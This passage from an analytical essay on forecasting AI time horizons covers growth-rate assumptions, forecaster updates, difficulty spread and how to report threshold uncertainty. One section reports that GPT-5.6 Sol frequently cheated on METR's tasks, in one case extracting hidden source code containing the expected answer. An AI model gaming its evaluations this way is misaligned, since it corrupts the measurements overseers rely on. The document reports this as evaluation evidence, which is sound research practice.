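When d is 1, the total is D·n. With D at four months, 20 doublings take 80 months if d is 1, 35 months if d is 0.9, and 132 months if d is 1.05. For any d below 1, the total has an upper limit of D/(1 − d), which is 40 months for d = 0.9 and 80 months for d = 0.95. After that time the horizon is infinite.

The forecasters chose a value below 1 because they expect AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. No finite horizon would describe such a system, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa accepts that this is a good argument for growth eventually becoming faster than exponential. However, it does not establish when the acceleration starts, which could be after AI has automated coding.

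Test results provide little help in choosing between growth paths. Moss also tried a path on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data barely moved his estimate of that date from his prior assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, leaned against treating the faster progress since 2024 as the start of such a path. Other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially, and a temporary boost from new training methods could explain all of these speedups.

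Kwa points out that the growth factor alone can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The effect is smaller but still large with Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025. The model's median was 2029 with those settings, but purely exponential growth moved the date to 2034. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030, so the growth factor matters much less if the present pace is fast.

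Kwa's range comes from changing one setting and holding the rest fixed, which may exaggerate the uncertainty. Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep the same required horizon after switching to exponential growth, because the switch also changes how he interprets long horizons. A forecaster who thinks every doubling is equally hard might also think that a much shorter horizon is enough to automate coding.

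Assumptions outside the horizon trend matter too. Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, their new model's date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was about five years later than their earlier model's. About two of those years came from assuming that early AI automation speeds up research less. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. The remaining year came from changes to other settings, mostly those for the horizon trend.

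### The forecasters' updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which developed the model, revised its forecasts in April 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had used a present doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, citing METR's enlarged task suite, the results of newer models and their own further analysis.

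Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of three working years and 10.7 short of one. If the doubling time stays constant, lowering it from 5.5 to four months brings the three-year date forward by about 18 months, and cutting the requirement to one year then brings the date forward by another six.

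The resulting date is September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. His forecast therefore still depends on growth becoming faster than the current exponential, because doublings get easier, AI helps with research, or both.

In August, the same forecasters demoted the time horizon to one of three methods. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had already raised the question of whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expresses doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It also notes that forecasts differ vastly because people disagree strongly about how fast horizon growth will accelerate.

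The forecasters now prefer a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the milestone in May 2028.

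The required uplift is less of a problem than the required horizon. Raising it to 32, the median value in the full model, would delay the date by less than four months. The current uplift is a bigger problem. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks the result is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current uplift of 1.04 would delay the date by almost two years, and an uplift of 4 would bring it forward by eight months. Forecasting with uplift avoids the uncertain horizon threshold but depends on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well.

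The third method uses an estimate of how AI companies' revenue rises with AI capability and a guess at what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the main settings for all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent.

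Overall, their forecasts became slightly earlier. They now assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude delays from regulation or deliberate slowdowns. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts with this update, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The AI Futures Project's blog, whose newest post is from October 2026, lists no later timelines update.

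### Difficulty spread in a model without horizons

Kwa responded to the sensitivity of the AI Futures model by building a simpler one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes this model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizon. Kwa argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine whether its growth will accelerate.

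Instead, his model predicts f, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate:

f = σ(v·(log E − log E_half))

Here E is effective compute, E_half is the amount needed to automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with E. If the tasks vary widely in how much effective compute they need, v is low and automation rises slowly.

The forecast therefore again includes a form of difficulty spread, 1/v. This spread covers differences between all research tasks, including differences in length, so it is broader than the spread among tasks of equal human time. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2.

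The effect on the date is large because the target is 99% automation. Going from 50% to 99% requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 4.6/v. Kwa assumes that in early 2026 computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that pace held, the rise would take 2.7 years at the low end of his range for 1/v and 7.5 years at the high end.

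The full model is less extreme, because automation speeds up further research. Even so, 1/v and the rate at which software improvements become harder to find are the two parameters that delay the date most. If 1/v were above 3.6, the median date for 99% automation would move from 2032 to 2036 or later. Variation in difficulty can therefore matter a great deal when the threshold requires AI to do nearly everything.

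### Near and distant thresholds compared

The table compares the effects of spread, slope and path on the same forecast. The forecast starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about that of Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of four months, a difficulty spread of 2.23 doublings and run-to-run noise of one doubling. The spread column gives the difference between this forecast and one with a spread of only one doubling. In the last two columns, each doubling takes 5% or 10% less time than the one before. All shifts are in months.

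| Threshold and success rate | Doublings to go | Wider spread (later) | Doubling time half a month longer (later) | Each doubling 5% quicker (earlier) | Each doubling 10% quicker (earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | 3.8 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| One month, 80% | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| One month, 99% | 9.5 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| 125 years, 50% | 14.3 | 0 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 26.2 |
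| 125 years, 80% | 16.4 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 20.1 | 32.7 |
| 125 years, 99% | 20.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 28.8 | 45.0 |

Spread has the largest effect only for the one-month threshold, when the required success rate is high and growth is close to exponential. At 80% success, it moves the date less than a month further than the error in the doubling time does, but at 99% it moves the date twice as far. If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, the growth path matters more than spread even at 99%.

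For the 125-year threshold, the growth path matters more than the spread at every success rate. The 10% case shifts the date by 26 months at 50% success, which is less than the 31 months between Moss's linear and quadratic dates, so it is not an extreme choice. The error in the doubling time also matters more than the spread at 50% and 80% success, and about as much at 99%.

The comparison overstates how much the spread matters, because it uses a range of one to 2.23 doublings, while estimates for METR's suite run only from about 2.0 to 2.23. The spread among real month-long projects is less certain. If it were three doublings, as in the earlier example, the 99% date would be 6.7 months later.

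Acceleration also weakens the effect of the spread. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wider spread delays the 99% date for one month by only 4.2 months, and the 99% date for 125 years by 1.4 months. A forecaster who expects strong acceleration therefore has little reason to measure the spread precisely for a distant threshold.

The spread compares more directly with the choice of threshold, because both change the number of doublings still to go. At 80% success, widening the spread from one doubling to 2.23 has the same effect as making the threshold 1.8 times as long; at 99%, the equivalent is 5.3 times as long. This holds on every growth path, provided the spread is the same at all lengths.

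Disagreements about the threshold are often much larger than that. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one outweighs the spread at 80% success but not at 99%. Lifland's 125 years is 1,500 times as long as METR's working month. On an exponential path with a four-month doubling time, that difference moves the date by 42 months, more than four times the effect of the wider spread even at 99% success.

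If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, the dates for the two thresholds are 18 months apart at 50% success, while that acceleration moves the 125-year date by 26 months. So the choice of threshold matters more than either the spread or the growth path when growth stays close to exponential, but with strong acceleration the path is the larger source of uncertainty for distant thresholds.

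## How to quantify and report uncertainty in a threshold claim

Nobody can check a forecast such as "AI will reach a one-month horizon in June 2027" unless it states the success rate, the kind of task and the method used to estimate the horizon. The success rate, for example, changes the date. METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. One working month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours and 5.8 above the 80% horizon. At four months per doubling, counting from 8 May 2026, when METR published the result, AI would reach the threshold after about 13.5 months at 50% success (June 2027) and 23 months at 80% (April 2028).

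Mythos Preview is a good worked example because all of its numbers come from one suite and one documented method, though newer systems have overtaken it.

### State the success rate and the kind of horizon

The success rate should depend on what the forecast is for. METR's note on the limits of time horizons says some work is worth automating only at 98% success or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. A forecast of when an AI will first complete a month-long project needs a much lower rate. The worked forecast uses 80%.

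At any success rate other than 50%, a forecaster also has to state whether the horizon is typical or marginal. Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons are 2.4 doublings apart, which implies a total spread of 2.8 doublings. If the difficulty spread is 2.23 doublings, run-to-run noise is about 1.7, because the squares of the two add up to the square of the total. The typical 80% horizon is then almost six hours, which puts the threshold 19 months away, compared with 23 months for the marginal horizon. The worked forecast uses 23 months because METR's 80% horizon is close to marginal.

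### State which tasks the claim covers

The kind of task can matter more than either of those choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, AI agents' success rate on the company's own research work rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the October figures, with each group placed at the middle of its range, has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, far below METR's figure for Mythos Preview, which came out months earlier.

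The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. The implied 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, because success depended less on task length than before. If this pattern continued, a forecaster who applied the 50% doubling time to the 80% horizon would greatly overestimate it. However, all four success rates are below 50%, so the 80% figures are extrapolations. Some of the weaker dependence on task length could also come from tasks that no agent can complete, which lower the success rate at every length.

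Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's figure, a gap of five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. Part of the gap comes from how task time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. His title goes too far, because METR's chart can be accurate about its own tasks and still be a bad guide to work inside an AI company.

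Even "research at OpenAI" only loosely describes a set of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Two more details matter for long thresholds: whether the work splits into independent pieces, and how much help the AI gets. On its results page, METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a month of unrelated customer requests is not a month-long task. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work for three years alone or only with a manager's usual feedback. The suite described in the note has no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so it does not test this, and the forecaster has to specify which level of help the threshold assumes.

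METR has started to test work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems had to design evaluations in one new task, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured only on automatically scored tasks is therefore not enough to support a claim about "AI research".

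### Keep errors that belong together

Errors in the horizon and the doubling time can have the same cause. An unusually easy set of long tasks makes the newest horizons too long and can also make the trend too steep, and both errors make the forecast date earlier. Drawing a value at random from the published interval for each quantity wrongly treats these errors as independent.

Joint resampling scores every system on the same redrawn set of tasks. Each set gives one trend line and one threshold date, so a level from one set is never paired with a slope from another. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of threshold dates.

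The alternative to resampling is to fit ability, difficulty and trend in a single statistical model, as Moss does. Nguyen and Fithian estimate ability and difficulty together but leave out release dates, so a forecaster using their model would have to carry the uncertainty in the ability estimates into a separate trend line. A joint model takes more work, but it can account for errors in the recorded human times, which METR's resampling treats as exact.

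ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried those errors through to the horizons and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent across tasks. If METR's contractors were instead all slower or all faster than the intended skilled person, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months.

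### Put a distribution on what lies beyond the suite

The longest tasks in the suite used for the Mythos Preview figures take about 30 hours, so resampling the suite can't capture uncertainty about month-long tasks. The forecaster has to make two assumptions about those longer tasks and should give a range for each.

The worked forecast assumes a bell curve for the difficulty spread, centred on 2.6 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.4. The centre is a little above the 2.23 doublings for METR's suite because real projects are probably more varied than tasks METR wrote to be scored automatically.

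The average difficulty of month-long tasks is also uncertain, since it could be higher or lower than their length suggests. The worked forecast represents this uncertainty with a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one doubling. This is the largest source of error in the number of doublings remaining, and the choice of distribution is entirely a judgment. Leaving it out gives a narrower interval, but only by assuming that the relation between human time and difficulty continues unchanged.

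### Vary one assumption, then all of them

Changing one assumption at a time shows which disagreements matter. The table gives the number of months from 8 May 2026 until AI reaches a time horizon of one working month. The second and third rows assume that an error in the 50% horizon changes the 80% horizon by the same factor.

| Assumption changed | Months at 50% success | Months at 80% success |
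|---|---|---|
| None (16 hours and 3 h 6 min, doubling every 4 months) | 13.5 | 23 |
| 50% horizon of 8.5 hours | 17 | 27 |
| 50% horizon of 55 hours | 6 | 16 |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 10 | 17 |
| Doubling time of 196 days | 22 | 37 |
| Difficulty spread of 3 doublings for month-long tasks | 13.5 | 25 |
| Month-long tasks one doubling harder than their length suggests | 17.5 | 27 |

The doubling time has the largest effect at 80% success, where the two alternatives are 20 months apart. The wider spread has the smallest effect, delaying the 80% date by 1.6 months on the fastest trend and 3.5 months on the slowest.

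Adding up the separate shifts does not give the combined effect, because assumptions can overlap. In METR's March review, leaving out the public tasks shortened Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 0.74 doublings, and correcting for errors in the recorded human times shortened it by 0.65. Added together, these shifts would delay a threshold date by 5.6 months. Making both changes at once reduced the horizon to 5 hours and 20 minutes, a delay of only 4.7 months. Errors in the recorded times had less effect once the public tasks were removed.

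The next step is therefore to vary everything together. For the 80% date, the worked forecast needs a distribution for the number of doublings and another for the doubling time:

- The number of doublings has a mean of 6.0, which is the original 5.8 plus an allowance for the wider spread. Its standard deviation is 1.25. This combines 0.69 for the measured horizon (from the width of METR's interval), 0.28 for the spread and 1 for the average difficulty of month-long tasks.
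- The doubling time is four months with probability 50%, 89 days with probability 25% and 196 days with probability 25%.

Multiplying the two gives a median of 24 months if the growth continues, with the middle 80% running from 16 to 41 months. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the interval for Mythos Preview is symmetric on a log scale and that the level is independent of the slope. Joint resampling would be a better method for anyone with METR's raw data.

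### Report probabilities, including the chance of never

AI ability could level off, as on one of Moss's growth paths, or more than a fifth of month-long tasks could stay beyond AI's reach, which would keep its 80% horizon below a month. The worked forecast gives these possibilities a combined probability of 10%. That number is also a judgment, and stating it separately lets a reader who disagrees replace it easily.

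If there is any chance that AI never reaches the threshold, the forecast has no average date and loses its highest percentiles. With a 10% chance of never, the median moves to June 2028 and there is no longer a 90th percentile. Reporting the probability that AI reaches the threshold by fixed dates avoids this problem.

| AI reaches an 80% horizon of one working month by | Probability |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 26% |
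| End of 2028 | 69% |
| End of 2029 | 84% |
| Never | 10% |

If the forecaster were certain of the four-month doubling time, the probability of reaching the threshold would fall from 26% to 18% by the end of 2027 and rise from 69% to 85% by the end of 2028. Rounding these figures to the nearest 5% would be more honest, since the inputs are rough.

### Report the slope separately

A forecast date depends on the pace of progress, the starting level and the definition of the threshold. Two forecasters who name the same year may disagree about all three, and new evidence often bears on only one. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, for example, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A forecaster who had published only a date could not tell readers which part of the forecast these results affect. ErnestScribbler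 also notes that METR may have timed stronger people on its harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but had no data to test this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence about the pace of progress, because it examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the growth of horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from four months to two, and the 80% threshold would be less than a year away. The worked forecast gives almost no weight to this possibility, because its fastest trend is only 1.4 times the four-month pace.

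Forecasters have reasons not to simply adopt the faster pace. The finding is about Anthropic's own capability index, which includes unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For public models, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons still double about every 3.6 months. A forecaster might reasonably give a two-month doubling time some weight, but readers can see the effect of that choice only if the forecast states its slope.

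### A model statement

Put together, the forecast reads:

> We forecast when an AI system, working without human feedback, will pass 80% of randomly chosen software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 167 hours and are similar to those in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. We give this a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028, and 85% by the end of 2029, and a 10% chance of never happening. We start from METR's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May 2026, with cheating scored as failure. We expect the horizon to double every four months, but give doubling times of 89 days and 196 days a 25% chance each. The suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so we had to assume how difficult month-long tasks are.

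This is much longer than "a one-month horizon by mid-2028", but most of it stays the same from one forecast to the next.

Later results allow a first check of the forecast. At four months per doubling, Mythos Preview's 16 hours should have become about 31 hours by early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Faisal reports that Astra can do tasks of about one working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, progress was about six weeks ahead of the forecast. Restarting the forecast from Astra with a doubling time of 3.6 months moves the 50% date from June 2027 to April. But METR had added much longer tasks to its suite by the time Astra came out, so some of the difference could come from the tasks rather than the systems.

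### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR already publishes much of what such a statement needs, but readers don't always notice it. Lee (2026) observed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people had to hover over the point for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's chart to see an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

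In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three results because the horizon depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software for running agents. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The last column converts each result into months at four months per doubling.

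| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Time to one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 15.5 months |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | already past |

The interval for the standard rule contains neither of the other two estimates. Confidence intervals describe the error from a limited sample of tasks and attempts, so they don't account for disagreement about what counts as success. Leaving the attempts out is not a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. At the upper end of the resulting interval, AI would have passed the one-month threshold about two years earlier.

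METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. This was good practice because reporting only the 11.3-hour figure, though consistent with METR's earlier work, would have hidden how much the estimate depended on one rule.

A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the AI could have solved the task honestly. The standard rule sets the probability of an honest success at zero, and the most generous rule sets it at one. A forecaster who needs a single distribution could instead give each cheating attempt a probability in between, based on the system's honest attempts at similar tasks, so that the interval includes this uncertainty. The interval would still be wide for Sol, because honest attempts were missing on some of the most informative tasks.

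### Forecasting questions that depend on the method

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters to predict the best 80% horizon that AI systems will reach. METR's estimates determine the answer, so participants are predicting METR's method along with AI progress.

Suppose a question had asked whether any system would reach an 80% horizon of 90 minutes by March 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the best candidate. METR's standard curve gives it about 70 minutes, so the answer is no. Fitting the same attempts at the same tasks with one slope shared by all systems gives 96 minutes, so the answer is yes. If horizons double every four months, the difference equals almost two months of progress, which matters a lot for a question with a year-end deadline.

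If METR hasn't measured the best system, a question about "the best horizon" can resolve as no even though AI has passed the threshold. METR warns on its results page that the page is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and in September 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

The choice of source for the current horizon also affects the threshold date. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, while the worked forecast uses 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, this difference shifts the threshold date by about six weeks.

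Since METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, a question can fix nearly all of this in advance. One possible wording is:

> Will METR publish results by 31 December 2027 that give any AI system an 80% horizon of at least 24 hours? The horizon is the point estimate from METR's logistic fit with a separate slope for each system. It uses the task suite and analysis code from METR's 20 November 2026 update and counts cheating as failure. If METR changes the suite or the method, the question resolves on the horizon recalculated from METR's public data with the 20 November 2026 suite and method. If the data do not allow this, or if METR has measured no system released in the second half of 2027, the question is void.

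The threshold should also lie well inside the range of the suite's tasks. On Time Horizon 1.1, the answer to a question about 167 hours would have depended mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. If the question is about ability beyond one suite, a panel of judges is probably better than a formula, although forecasters then have to predict how the panel will judge.

### Comparing difficulty assumptions on hidden tasks

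Within the tested range, forecasters can compare assumptions about difficulty by scoring each model's predictions on tasks left out of its fit. The score should be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. The Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), is proper, and lower scores are better. If an AI really passes 70% of some group of tasks, predicting 70% for each attempt gives an average score of 0.21, while predicting 90% gives 0.25.

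Nguyen and Fithian also use a score that tests a horizon directly, where a lower total is better. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. Suppose an AI passes nine out of ten attempts at tasks of about one hour. A claimed horizon just above an hour gets a penalty of 0.8 for the one failure, and a horizon just below gets 1.8 for the nine successes, so the longer horizon scores better. With seven passes, the penalties are 2.4 and 1.4, so the shorter horizon scores better. The penalties are equal at eight passes out of ten, which is the success rate that defines an 80% horizon.

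This score could test Moss's claim about METR's 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the comparison would depend only on tasks between Moss's figure of 0.8 minutes and METR's figure of 15 minutes, because both figures would score the same on all other tasks. If Sonnet passed more than 80% of its attempts at tasks in that range, METR's figure would score better.

Forecasters should hold out whole families of tasks. Otherwise, a flexible model could do well on a held-out task just because it was fitted to a similar one. When scoring the models, counting each family equally is closer to what a forecaster needs, because month-long projects will mostly come from new families. Counting each task equally instead favours models that predict the largest families well.

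Scores for single attempts can't separate the spread in task difficulty from run-to-run noise, as the earlier example of a steady and an erratic AI showed. To separate them, a forecaster has to score all of an AI's attempts at a task together. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a model can do well on this joint score and still estimate the success curve badly, so a forecaster should report both single-attempt and joint scores.

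None of these scores can validate the part of a forecast that extends beyond the suite. In the earlier example with a bend at 30 hours, the three assumptions agree on every task up to 30 hours, so they get identical scores on any hidden family from the suite, even though they lead to very different dates.

Hiding the longest tasks is a harder test. A forecaster could fit each model to tasks under four hours and score its predictions on those between 4 and 30 hours. This extrapolates about three doublings, slightly more than the 2.5 from 30 hours to a working month. A model that failed would be a poor choice for extrapolating to a month, but one that passed could still fail there, because difficulty may start to rise faster at any length. METR added longer tasks in November, so forecasters can run a better test by fitting models to the old suite and scoring them on the new tasks. They can't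 test models this way for a threshold of 125 years, because nobody will have tasks that long.
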